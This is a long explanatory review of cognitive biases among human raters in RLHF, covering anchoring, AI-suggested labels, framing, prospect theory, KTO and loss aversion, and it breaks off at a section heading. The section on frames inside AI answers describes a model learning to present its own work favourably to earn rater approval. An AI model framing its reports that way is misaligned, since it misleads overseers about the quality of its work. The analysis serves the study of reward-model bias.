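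People may also reasonably infer that the number they see is close to the answer. It would be odd to tell someone that Everest is over 2,000 feet high unless its height were somewhere near that figure. Suppose a person's own guess is typically off by s and they expect the hint to be off by h. If the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate moves a fraction s²/(s² + h²) of the way from the guess to the hint. That fraction is a half when s and h are both 10 points, and falls to a fifth if the person is more certain and s is 5. This explains why anchors matter more when people know less, and why visible dice might have no effect.

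The theory that people follow an anchor because they consider it informative doesn't fully explain anchoring. In a 1999 experiment with social security numbers, Chapman and Johnson asked participants what they thought of the anchor. About 34% considered it informative, but their answers followed it much less closely than the other participants' answers did. The theory predicts the opposite, although people may not know what influenced them.

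According to a fourth theory, scale distortion, the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not their view of the thing they are judging. After people see a small number, larger numbers on the same scale seem bigger than they otherwise would, so people choose a lower one to express the same opinion.

Röseler and colleagues note in their paper on the pooled dataset that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted. This matters for raters because the theories differ on which tasks are at risk. If anchors only distort how people use a scale, they will affect scores but not choices between two answers, whereas if they change which reasons come to mind, they will affect choices too. Anchoring disappeared in the two 2025 experiments that replaced typed estimates with a visual scale or a choice between two options. This is only weak evidence that RLHF comparisons are safe from anchoring,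 because the researchers had changed the format to allow faster responses, not to study comparisons.

### Which raters see an anchor?

Raters in a standard RLHF comparison see neither a score nor anyone else's verdict. They may see an item number on the screen, but incidental numbers of that sort had no effect in the phone experiment. The answers themselves can contain anchors. A rater judging a chatbot's statement that Chicago has 5 million people is in much the same position as the students who saw a high anchor in 1995, although none of the experiments above tested people judging a chatbot's statements.

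Other rating tasks have more obvious anchors. Some show raters a scored reference answer, and others show a label that an AI or another rater has proposed. In scalable oversight, raters often read an AI's critique before forming their own opinion.

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate replies from three early chatbots for readability and coherence on an open-ended scale. Just over half also saw a reference reply scored 100 for both qualities. Seeing the reference raised the average rating from 58.92 to 72.94 when workers rated both qualities on one screen, and from 61.25 to 69.02 when they rated them separately.

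The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number or the text of the reference caused the increase. The increase may not have been an error, because workers without a reference had to decide for themselves what a score of 50 or 100 meant. A uniform increase also doesn't harm a reward model, because adding ten points to every score leaves the difference between any two answers unchanged. The danger comes from anchors that differ between answers, such as a proposed score of 90 for one and 60 for another.

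The reference also made workers agree more with each other in three of the four comparisons. For coherence rated on its own screen, the measure of agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Higher agreement does not show that the ratings improved, since these workers had all seen the same anchor.

Raters may also anchor on their own first judgment. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined over 300,000 labels that almost 600 people had given to results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *The Crowd is Made of People*. These judges were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour. Later labels in a session were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" if the first was "perfect", and 9% more likely to be "bad" if the first was "bad".

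Matches with a judge's first label were most common for the second label and became rarer until some time after the tenth, as they would if an anchor were fading. A consistently lenient judge could also produce matches without anchoring, but they would be as common for the fiftieth label as for the second. Judges whose standards drift during a session would also show a decline, so these data favour anchoring without proving it. Earlier experiments disagree even about the direction in which one document shifts the label of the next.

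Thomas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eickhoff in which judges labelled documents from made-up descriptions and did not adjust their labels after seeing the real content. Thomas and colleagues regard this as an extreme case because Eickhoff designed the task to produce the bias.

### Checking an AI's suggestion

Many raters now correct labels that an AI has filled in, which is faster than labelling from scratch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Workers saw a table from a company report with a value said to come from an AI, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

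Workers made the right decision about two thirds of the time. They caught 82% of the values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to recognise. But they did not simply defer to the AI. On one table, only 21% of the workers accepted a suggested value that was correct but seemed to break the rules.

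Workers treated later suggestions the same whether the first three were all correct or all incorrect, so their first impression of the AI's accuracy did not last. They rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, when each rejection required the extra effort of supplying the right value, but overall accuracy barely changed. A small bonus for the most accurate workers had no meaningful effect. Among workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views of it missed more errors.

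The experiment does not measure how far a suggestion pulls people towards it, because every worker saw suggestions. The workers who missed a rule-based error might have made the same mistake without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people who corrected machine-made labels made more systematic errors, while those who labelled from scratch made more random ones.

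That difference can make suggestions look better than they are. Suppose that raters working alone are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A correct suggestion raises this to 85% and a wrong one lowers it to 50%, which corresponds to a bias b of nearly 0.9 towards whatever the AI proposes. If the AI is right about 80% of the items, the results are as follows:

| Raters per item | Majority is right, without suggestions | Majority is right, with suggestions |
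|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 90% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Suggestions help a single rater but harm a large panel, because everyone who sees the same wrong suggestion is pulled the same way. A developer who tested suggestions only on individual raters would see only the improvement. Most items get a few raters at most, and suggestions may well be worthwhile for those items. But a reward model also averages over many similar items, so if the AI's suggestions repeat the same kind of mistake, the reward model can learn it even when each item has only one rater.

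Developers probably can't avoid the problem by hiring people who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues) analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found no evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait. People swayed by one anchor were not reliably swayed by the next. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (Weber and Röseler) then used a test designed to measure susceptibility, but it was no more reliable, though the study had only 78 participants. Attitudes to AI look more useful for choosing raters to check AI suggestions, but sceptical workers in the study by Beck and colleagues also rejected more correct values.

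Changing the task is easier. Raters can record their own judgment before the suggestion appears, although this loses some of the time that suggestions save and may leave raters attached to their first answer, like the judges in Eickhoff's experiment. A developer can also measure how strongly suggestions pull raters in that task by hiding the suggestion for a random share of items and comparing the labels.

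## Does the wording of a question change what raters say?

A framing effect occurs when people choose or judge differently because the same options are described differently, such as when a patient is told that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die. The AI papers that cite framing rely mainly on experiments that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Very large replications of two of those experiments found both effects, but they were only about half as strong as in the original results.

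### Lives saved and dollars saved

In the disease problem, people imagine that their country expects a disease to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. One group reads that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people will die, while under B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths, as prospect theory predicts.

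In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues gave this problem to 6,271 people and found an effect size (d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. If the two programmes are equally popular overall, the original effect means that about 75% of people choose the certain programme in one frame and 25% in the other, and the replication effect means that 64% and 36% do. The difference between frames was significant in 86% of the 36 samples and significantly reversed in none, and its size varied no more between samples than chance would explain.

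In the shopping problem, people imagine buying one item for $15 and another for $125, and learn that a branch 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. Either way, the trip saves $5 on the same total bill. In 1981, 68% of people said they would go when the discount was on the cheaper item, and 29% when it was on the more expensive one. For Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues gave 7,228 people a version with updated prices, in which the items were a vase and a wall hanging. This time 49% and 32% said they would go, and the odds ratio fell from 4.96 to 2.06.

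In the Boltzmann model, that corresponds to a fall in the bias term b from 1.60 to 0.72. Both framing effects therefore belong under "shrank", although a bias of about 0.72 misled the majority in the earlier worked example.

A smaller study of the shopping problem probably doesn't count against the effect, although Sobkow and colleagues reported that it had not replicated. They gave 202 Polish adults a version in which the trip saved 5 zloty, little more than a dollar. Only 19.4% would make the trip for the cheap item and 11.5% for the expensive one, and the difference was not significant. The odds ratio works out to about 1.8, close to the Many Labs 2 figure, but with so few people the data fit any ratio from about 0.8 to 4.

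### Marks and prohibitions

Sobkow and colleagues also repeated a 2006 experiment by Peters and colleagues that is much closer to rating a chatbot than choosing a health programme is. Participants graded students' work on a scale from −3 to 3. Some saw the percentage of answers each student got right (such as 76% correct), and others saw the percentage the student got wrong (24% incorrect). The average grade was 1.18 with the positive description and 0.69 with the negative one. This gap of about 0.5 points was smaller than the original study's 0.8, but the effect was still large (d of about 0.8). One study of 202 people can't establish the size of the effect, but it suggests that frames can change judgments of quality as well as choices between gambles.

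The evidence on "allow" and "forbid" is harder to interpret. In a survey experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues count this effect as successfully replicated in Many Labs 1 and report a d of 1.96, far above the original. An effect that large would mean roughly 85% opposing the speeches under one wording and 15% under the other.

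The most likely explanation may be how the answers were coded. "Yes" means opposite things in the two versions, so if the analysis compared raw answers, even people with consistent views would produce an enormous difference. The original figure listed beside the 1.96, 0.65, also seems to be on a different scale. It is the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the corresponding d is about 0.36. The wording effect may well be real, but 1.96 is too unreliable to use in a model of raters. The question matters for RLHF because a developer could ask raters either whether a chatbot should be allowed to answer a request or whether it should be forbidden to.

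### Is it a mistake to respond to a frame?

An old objection to framing research is that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. "Programme A will save 200 people" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live, which would make the certain programme more attractive in that version. Word choice can also hint at what the speaker thinks. A teacher who reports how many answers a student got wrong, rather than how many were right, is probably disappointed. People who pick up on such hints are not obviously irrational.

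Some of the replication evidence fits this objection. In another experiment, Sobkow and colleagues asked people to rate how morally acceptable each choice was in a version of the disease problem. On a five-point scale, the certain programme scored 3.63 when its description mentioned lives saved and 3.00 when it mentioned deaths, while the gamble scored 3.15 in both frames. Only the certain programme's description leaves some of the 600 people unmentioned, so we would expect this pattern if people were filling in the gap, though a single modest study can't establish that. Many Labs 1 also found that people treat the form of a question as information. Participants reported watching more television when the answer options covered longer viewing times, and this effect replicated at its original size.

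Missing information can't easily explain the shopping problem, however, because both versions state the prices, the saving and the length of the trip. It can't explain the grades either, since 24% incorrect implies 76% correct. The tone of the description gave no real information about the student, because the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random. But participants had no way of knowing that, and might have taken the tone as a hint.

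For training an AI, whether raters' labels reflect the quality of the answers matters more than whether the raters are rational. A sensible but false inference from the wording harms the labels as much as carelessness does. The objection does change the remedy, though. If raters are inferring what the question leaves out, a designer can state both outcomes, that 200 people will live and 400 will die. If they are responding to tone, complete information may not be enough.

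### Fifteen people and two pairs of prompts

To test framing in an AI safety task, Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer certain requests. The requests included two pairs that the researchers considered equivalent apart from their wording. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between the two versions across both pairs, and the shift was significant for one pair (p = 0.025).

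The survey is too small to give more than a very rough estimate of the effect's size. The published figures imply shifts of roughly 26 and 10 points, but for the larger one, the data are consistent with a true shift anywhere from about 4 to 48 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also count a shift in either direction as positive, so random variation in the answers would produce an average shift of about 8 points even if wording had no effect.

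Only about 13% of the survey's participants (two people) moved by 15 points or more on either pair, which is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 26 points. To produce that average, those two would have had to cross nearly the whole scale while everyone else moved almost 15 points in the same direction.

The same paper contains a better test, which uses PluriHarms, an existing dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of those requests to be equivalent.

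| Subject of the request | Raters | Average harm rating, first and second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The request about the app also appeared in the survey of 15 people, and with 90 raters its average score moved by only 1.1 points. More than a fifth of the raters gave the two versions very different scores, but the differences went about equally in both directions. That is random error, and the wording may not have caused it. People also give different scores to identical items on different occasions, and the analysis has no pair of identical requests for comparison.

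Ratings shift systematically only for the reactor request, and its two versions are arguably not equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second sounds more like a misguided attempt at efficiency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in wording could be considered meaningful, and that only one researcher made these judgments. Three pairs are also too few to show how often rewording a request shifts the average rating. Monin and Oppenheimer raised the same objection to the use of single examples in Many Labs 1.

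### Instructions that the designer writes

None of those results concerns the questions developers ask raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the wording of instructions among the basic design decisions in RLHF and notes that developers make these decisions very differently, often without fully explaining why.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point per move and gaining points for coins and for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", wording meant to make them add up the points within each route. A third chose the path that "reflects better decision-making",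 wording meant to make them consider how far each route fell short of the best possible play.

With nine people per group, the question about outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the intended standard, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. The statistical test compared individual choices, and each person made dozens of them, so the significant result may reflect the habits of a few participants. In a follow-up with ten people per group and a game that involved chance, neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended standard. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices towards a different standard.

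Other changes to the task worked better. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people each route's score under one of the two standards, their choices moved clearly towards that standard, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the scores also worked in the same game, but only the training in the simpler standard carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect that learning the harder standard and then a second game tired people out. These results come from a game with known scores, which chatbot answers lack, but they suggest that designers who want raters to apply a particular standard should explain it and practise it with them rather than rely on the wording of the question.

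Strictly speaking, these questions are not frames, because outcomes and decision-making are different things to judge. Many rating instructions likewise ask raters to judge different things. Suppose that answer A is more useful than B by 1 and less safe by 1. If the instructions lead raters to weight usefulness at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, A leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons at β = 1. With the weights reversed, A wins 45%, so the reward model learns the opposite ranking even though no rater has made an error.

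Shuffling the instructions would not fix this the way shuffling the order of answers corrects a bias towards the first one. It would produce a 50% split, a compromise between two standards that the developer may never have wanted. Assigning two wordings at random is still a useful test of how much the verdicts depend on phrasing, but the developer then has to decide which question they meant to ask.

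What raters know about the purpose of their work can also change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered differently when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they thought it should have.

### Frames inside the AI's answer

Developers can quickly reword an instruction, but framing within an answer is harder to control because the AI produces it and training can reinforce it. For example, one answer may report that a program passes 76% of its tests and another that it fails 24%. If raters score the first more highly, as the graders in the Polish study did with students, training will make favourable descriptions more common, even though no one intended this. Moving the answer to a different place on the screen doesn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't remove a preference for length.

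Framing bias does little harm when two answers differ only in their framing, but it becomes a problem when a favourable frame makes up for worse content. A bias of 0.72, as in the large shopping replication, would decide many close comparisons if it carried over to chatbot answers. None of the experiments above varied the frame inside a chatbot's answer, and whether the bias carries over remains untested.

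Comparing two answers side by side may partly protect raters from framing effects. In the replications, each person saw only one frame, as does a rater who scores a single answer. A rater who sees "90% survive" next to "10% die" can notice that the two statements agree. But if training has already taught the AI to prefer favourable frames, both answers may use one, and comparing them will no longer reveal the framing.

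The objection that wording carries information also seems weaker when raters judge an AI's work. People can reasonably treat a speaker's choice of words as a hint when the speaker chose them to inform. But an AI that has learned to describe its work in whatever way earns approval gives no such hint, and raters who read its wording as they would a colleague's will be misled.

Developers can test a reward model for this bias without running a new experiment on people. They can take existing answers, replace each favourable description with its unfavourable equivalent, and compare the reward model's scores. A consistent gap would measure the bias in the reward model but wouldn't show whether it came from raters, because a reward model built on a language model may have learned the preference from ordinary text before any rater was involved. To find out whether raters share the bias, developers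 would have to show them the same answers in both framings, with each rater seeing only one.

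## Do people weigh losses and delays as some training objectives assume?

The disease problem is an application of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. One training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), derives its objective from the theory. Prospect theory has replicated well for gambles with money. KTO also works well, but its default settings leave out loss aversion, so its success is little evidence of whether raters are loss averse.

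### How prospect theory values a gamble

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, often what they have now. Write z for the outcome and z₀ for the reference point. The value of the outcome is then:

- for gains, v(z) = (z − z₀)^α
- for losses, v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α

An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. It also makes people cautious about possible gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The loss-aversion coefficient λ measures how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. The theory also has a weighting function, which makes rare outcomes count for more than their probability warrants.

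A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 pays $25 on average. Under the 1992 estimates, ignoring probability weighting, the win is worth 150^0.88, or 82, and the loss is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129. Half of each adds up to about −24, so a typical person would refuse the bet. They would accept it only if the prize were at least about $251.

### From gambles to a training objective

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses simpler feedback than the comparisons in standard RLHF. Each answer needs only a label, desirable or undesirable. Training starts with two copies of a language model and changes only one of them. The unchanged copy is called the reference model.

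The outcome z is the logarithm of the probability that the changing model writes the answer divided by the probability that the reference model writes it. So z is 0.69 if training has doubled the answer's probability and −0.69 if training has halved it. The reference point z₀ is the average of z over the answers that the changing model would produce. Calculating this average exactly is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

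Prospect theory's power curve makes training numerically unstable, so they replace it with the logistic function:

- value of a desirable answer = λ_D × logistic(k(z − z₀))
- value of an undesirable answer = λ_U × logistic(k(z₀ − z))

The KTO paper writes the constant k as β, but this constant is not the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann model. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value. With λ_D = 1 and k = 0.1, a desirable answer at the reference point has a value of 0.50. Moving the answer 10 units above that point raises its value to 0.73, but moving it from 20 to 30 units above raises its value only from 0.88 to 0.95.

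Because the curve flattens in both directions, answers far from the reference point have little influence on training. This helps when a rater has mislabelled a bad answer as desirable and the model is very unlikely to write it, but does harm when the label is right and the answer is hard to learn.

| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| The outcome is usually an amount of money | The outcome is a change in how likely the model is to write an answer |
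| The reference point is often what the person has now | The reference point is the average change over the model's own answers |
| Sensitivity diminishes away from the reference point | Kept, with a logistic curve |
| Losses weigh more than gains (median λ of 2.25) | Two adjustable weights, equal by default |
| People misjudge probabilities | Left out |

The change of outcome matters most for the psychology, because a rater reads an answer and never sees z, which describes the state of the model. The two weights also depend on an answer's label, whereas λ in prospect theory depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. A desirable answer that has fallen below the reference point keeps the weight λ_D, although it would count as a loss in prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect labels to match gains and losses by the end of training, when all desirable answers should lie above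 the reference point and all undesirable ones below it.

### Does KTO work because people are loss averse?

If KTO worked by matching human loss aversion, it should do best when undesirable answers weigh about twice as much as desirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several ratios on a 7-billion-parameter model with equal numbers of each, holding the weight on undesirable answers (λ_U) at 1 and varying the weight on desirable ones (λ_D).

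| λ_D | Weight of undesirable to desirable | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 to 1 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 to 1 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 to 1 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.5 to 1 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

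The ratio closest to the human estimate scored below equal weights on three of the four benchmarks, and on hard reasoning it scored 22 points lower. Gaps of a point or two may be noise. After adjusting for how many answers of each kind the data contain, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that weighting undesirable answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. That would be because toxic answers do more damage, regardless of how raters feel about losses.

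In practice, the weights mostly correct for unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers, they raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a rival method, also describes the weights as a correction for unbalanced data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, says KTO accounts for human loss aversion, but in its formula the two weights are settings to be tuned.

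Other parts of the objective matter. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics and hard reasoning scores by about 4 points each. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut the hard reasoning score from 52.6 to 6.1. But a straight line has no limit, so training can keep improving its objective by making undesirable answers ever less likely. This could ruin a model whether or not people have diminishing sensitivity.

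None of this is evidence against KTO as a training method. It scored 53.5 on school mathematics, against 40.0 for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to one from the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also make the broader claim that established methods such as DPO succeed partly because they reflect human biases. They call such objectives human-aware losses. But their definition requires only that value never falls as the outcome improves relative to a reference point, so an objective can qualify without loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. They also acknowledge that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text.

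*Humanline*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, makes it easier to separate how well a training method performs from whether its assumptions about people are true. In it, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) put probability weighting back in. In their example, a person treats a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%. They assume that people misjudge the likelihood of an AI's outputs in the same way, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

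With Liu and colleagues' method, a small model learning mathematics reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The rewards depended on format and on whether the final answer was correct, so there were no rater biases to match. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still play a part because the model reasons in human language. A simpler explanation is that their method makes training more stable by limiting how far each step can move the model.

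### How well has prospect theory replicated?

The largest direct test is *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), by Ruggeri and colleagues. They gave 17 choices from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. Each participant answered every question in an online survey, and the choices were hypothetical, as in the original.

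When all countries were combined, 16 of the 17 questions (94%) replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts, which compare two questions to test a prediction of the theory. Within individual countries, 81% of the effects were significant in the original direction, and 77% were smaller than in 1979. For example, 65% of people in the original study preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, while 51% chose the equivalent option in the replication. The reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses, replicated least often, in 73% of the tests across countries. The other five predictions replicated in every country.

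Most of these patterns therefore survived, with some shrinkage, but loss aversion was not one of the six effects. Measuring λ requires gambles that mix gains with losses, because when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both options equally and cannot change which one is better. The 94% figure supports prospect theory's account of risk, including risk aversion, but does not establish the size of λ.

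The best evidence on λ is *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. It found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This mean is a little below the famous estimate of 2.25. That estimate came from only 25 graduate students making hypothetical choices, as a 2021 working paper of the same title notes (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021).

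Two earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt reported 1.49 for consumers' brand choices in 2014. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data behind 19 estimates and got 1.31. The practical difference is easiest to see in how large a prize people would need to accept a 50% chance of losing $100, if α stays at 0.88.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Prize needed |
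|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | $251 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | $214 |
| Brown and colleagues, median of reported estimates | 1.69 | $182 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, 2014 | 1.49 | $157 |
| Walasek and colleagues, 2018 | 1.31 | $136 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | $100 |

Brown and colleagues' estimate suggests that average loss aversion survived replication, while Walasek and colleagues' suggests that it shrank, with λ exceeding 1 by only a quarter as much as it did in 1992. Brown and colleagues found limited signs of publication bias. Unpublished papers gave estimates of λ about 0.27 lower, but the difference was not significant. Money was the reward in 83% of the studies they analyzed. Estimates varied considerably between studies, and recorded features such as the type of participant and reward explained only 14% of the variation.

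### Is loss aversion general?

Even if λ averages about 2, many people may not be loss averse at all. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real payments on representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in total. One question offered a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $12. This bet loses a dollar on average, and with α at 0.88, only people with a λ below about 0.85 should take it. In the representative sample, 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who predicted the results were close for the students but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

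Across several questions, about half of the public were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses. Among students, between 16% and 32% were. Only 39% of the public preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, even though the gamble was worth more on average and carried no possible loss, so a general taste for gambling doesn't explain their loss tolerance. Removing the least attentive participants didn't change the conclusion.

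These results conflict with the meta-analysis, in which studies of the general population found slightly higher values of λ than studies of students. Chapman and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions in many earlier studies could not detect loss tolerance. For example, one well-known survey of the general population offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it could not identify people who would accept a bet that did.

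This matters for RLHF because raters are seldom a representative sample or a class of undergraduates. In Chapman and colleagues' data, 31% of college-educated Americans under 35 were loss tolerant, similar to the students. A developer who hires young graduates might therefore need a different value of λ from one who hires from the general public, even for gambles. Many Labs 2 found little difference between laboratory and online samples, but Chapman and colleagues' students and public sample both answered online, so the difference between them lies in who took part.

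Some researchers object more fundamentally that evidence for loss aversion often has another explanation. In the classic mug experiment, people who have just received a mug ask more for it than others will pay. David Gal repeated this as a graduate student in 2003 and got the usual result, but he told Undark, in *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), that most participants did not seem to care much about the mugs. He began to suspect that the result came from inertia, the tendency of people to keep what they have, whether a mug or money, when neither option excites them. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists continue to believe in loss aversion despite evidence against it.

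Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, dispute some of that evidence and defend a loss aversion that depends on circumstances. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, had already found that loss aversion is more likely to appear when the safe option is presented as the status quo, when the stakes are high, and in long experiments where people get no feedback and struggle to calculate the average payoff. A rater's work seems to resemble the last of these conditions, but it doesn't seem to involve high stakes for the rater.

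The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither position justifies a developer using a single λ, estimated from gambles, for every rating task. The inertia explanation hardly applies to raters, who own neither of the answers they are comparing.

### Delays and short-sighted judgment

Short-sightedness, or myopia, is also on Shah and colleagues' list of rater biases. Its best-studied form is temporal discounting, or valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards too, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Each additional step reduces the value by the same proportion, but people often give extra weight to immediate rewards, which psychologists call present bias. For example, someone may take $100 today over $110 in a month, yet prefer $110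 in 13 months to $100 in 12.

A second project led by Ruggeri, published in 2022, tested temporal discounting and five related anomalies, including present bias, on 13,629 people in 61 countries. The anomalies appeared consistently across the sample, and people on lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest. Choices varied with a country's inequality and financial conditions. Temporal discounting is therefore well supported, but developers cannot assume that raters everywhere discount at the same rate.

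It is less clear how discounting applies to rating text, since raters receive nothing sooner by choosing one answer over another. They may well prefer a solved homework problem to an explanation that would teach the student more, but perhaps only because they never find out how the student does on the exam. If so, showing them the later results would help, whereas raters who discount delayed results might still give them too little weight.

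Myopic loss aversion combines short-sightedness with loss aversion. Benartzi and Thaler proposed it in 1995 to explain why investors demand such high returns from shares. With λ = 2.25 and, for simplicity, α = 1, a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 has a value of 100 − 112.5 = −12.5, so a loss-averse person refuses it. Two tosses judged together have a 25% chance of losing $200, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of winning $400. Their total value is 37.5, so the same person would accept the pair. This result depends on λ. At 1.955, the mean in Brown and colleagues, even the single toss is worth taking.

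In RLHF, a parallel would be if raters who score a conversation one reply at a time penalised bad replies more heavily than raters who judge the whole conversation. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to the two formats, though a difference could also arise because a later reply corrected an earlier mistake.

### What does a rater have to lose?

In the experiments on λ, people usually gain or lose money themselves, or imagine doing so. Raters judge text for someone else, so a wrong drug dose in an answer harms the user, not the rater. Raters do risk losing pay or future work if a checker rejects their verdict, which might encourage them to guess what the checker wants.

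Raters could still weigh an answer's flaws more heavily than its merits. Suppose that, relative to what a rater expects, answer A has merits worth 2 and a flaw worth −1, while answer B has merits worth 0.5 and no flaws. A is better by 0.5 and should win 62% of comparisons at β = 1. If raters multiply the flaw by 1.955, B leads by 0.455 and A wins only 39%. The reward model would then learn to give higher scores to bland answers that avoid mistakes. However, Metz and colleagues cite evidence that people training learning agents gave more praise than criticism, which hints at a different pattern.

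We can't infer from benchmark scores which pattern raters follow. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose their weights by how well the trained models performed, and their human judges only picked the better of two answers. To estimate λ for raters, researchers could take many answers and make two versions of each, one with a useful detail added and one with an error added, choosing changes that experts consider equally important to the user. If the error moved raters' scores twice as far as the detail, λ would be about 2.

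The experts' judgment is essential to that test because a serious error often should outweigh a helpful detail. If raters already weigh flaws correctly, correcting for a λ of 2.25 would make the trained model treat every error as less than half as serious as it is.

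## Do incidental cues prime raters?

Psychologists use "priming" for two different effects. In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. In behavioural priming, often called social priming, a passing cue such as a picture of money is supposed to change people's attitudes or conduct. Warnings in AI papers that cues may prime raters refer to something like behavioural priming, which has mostly failed in large replications. Two experiments report priming among people judging AI outputs, but in both, the supposed prime contained information that participants had good reason to use.

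### Recognising words faster

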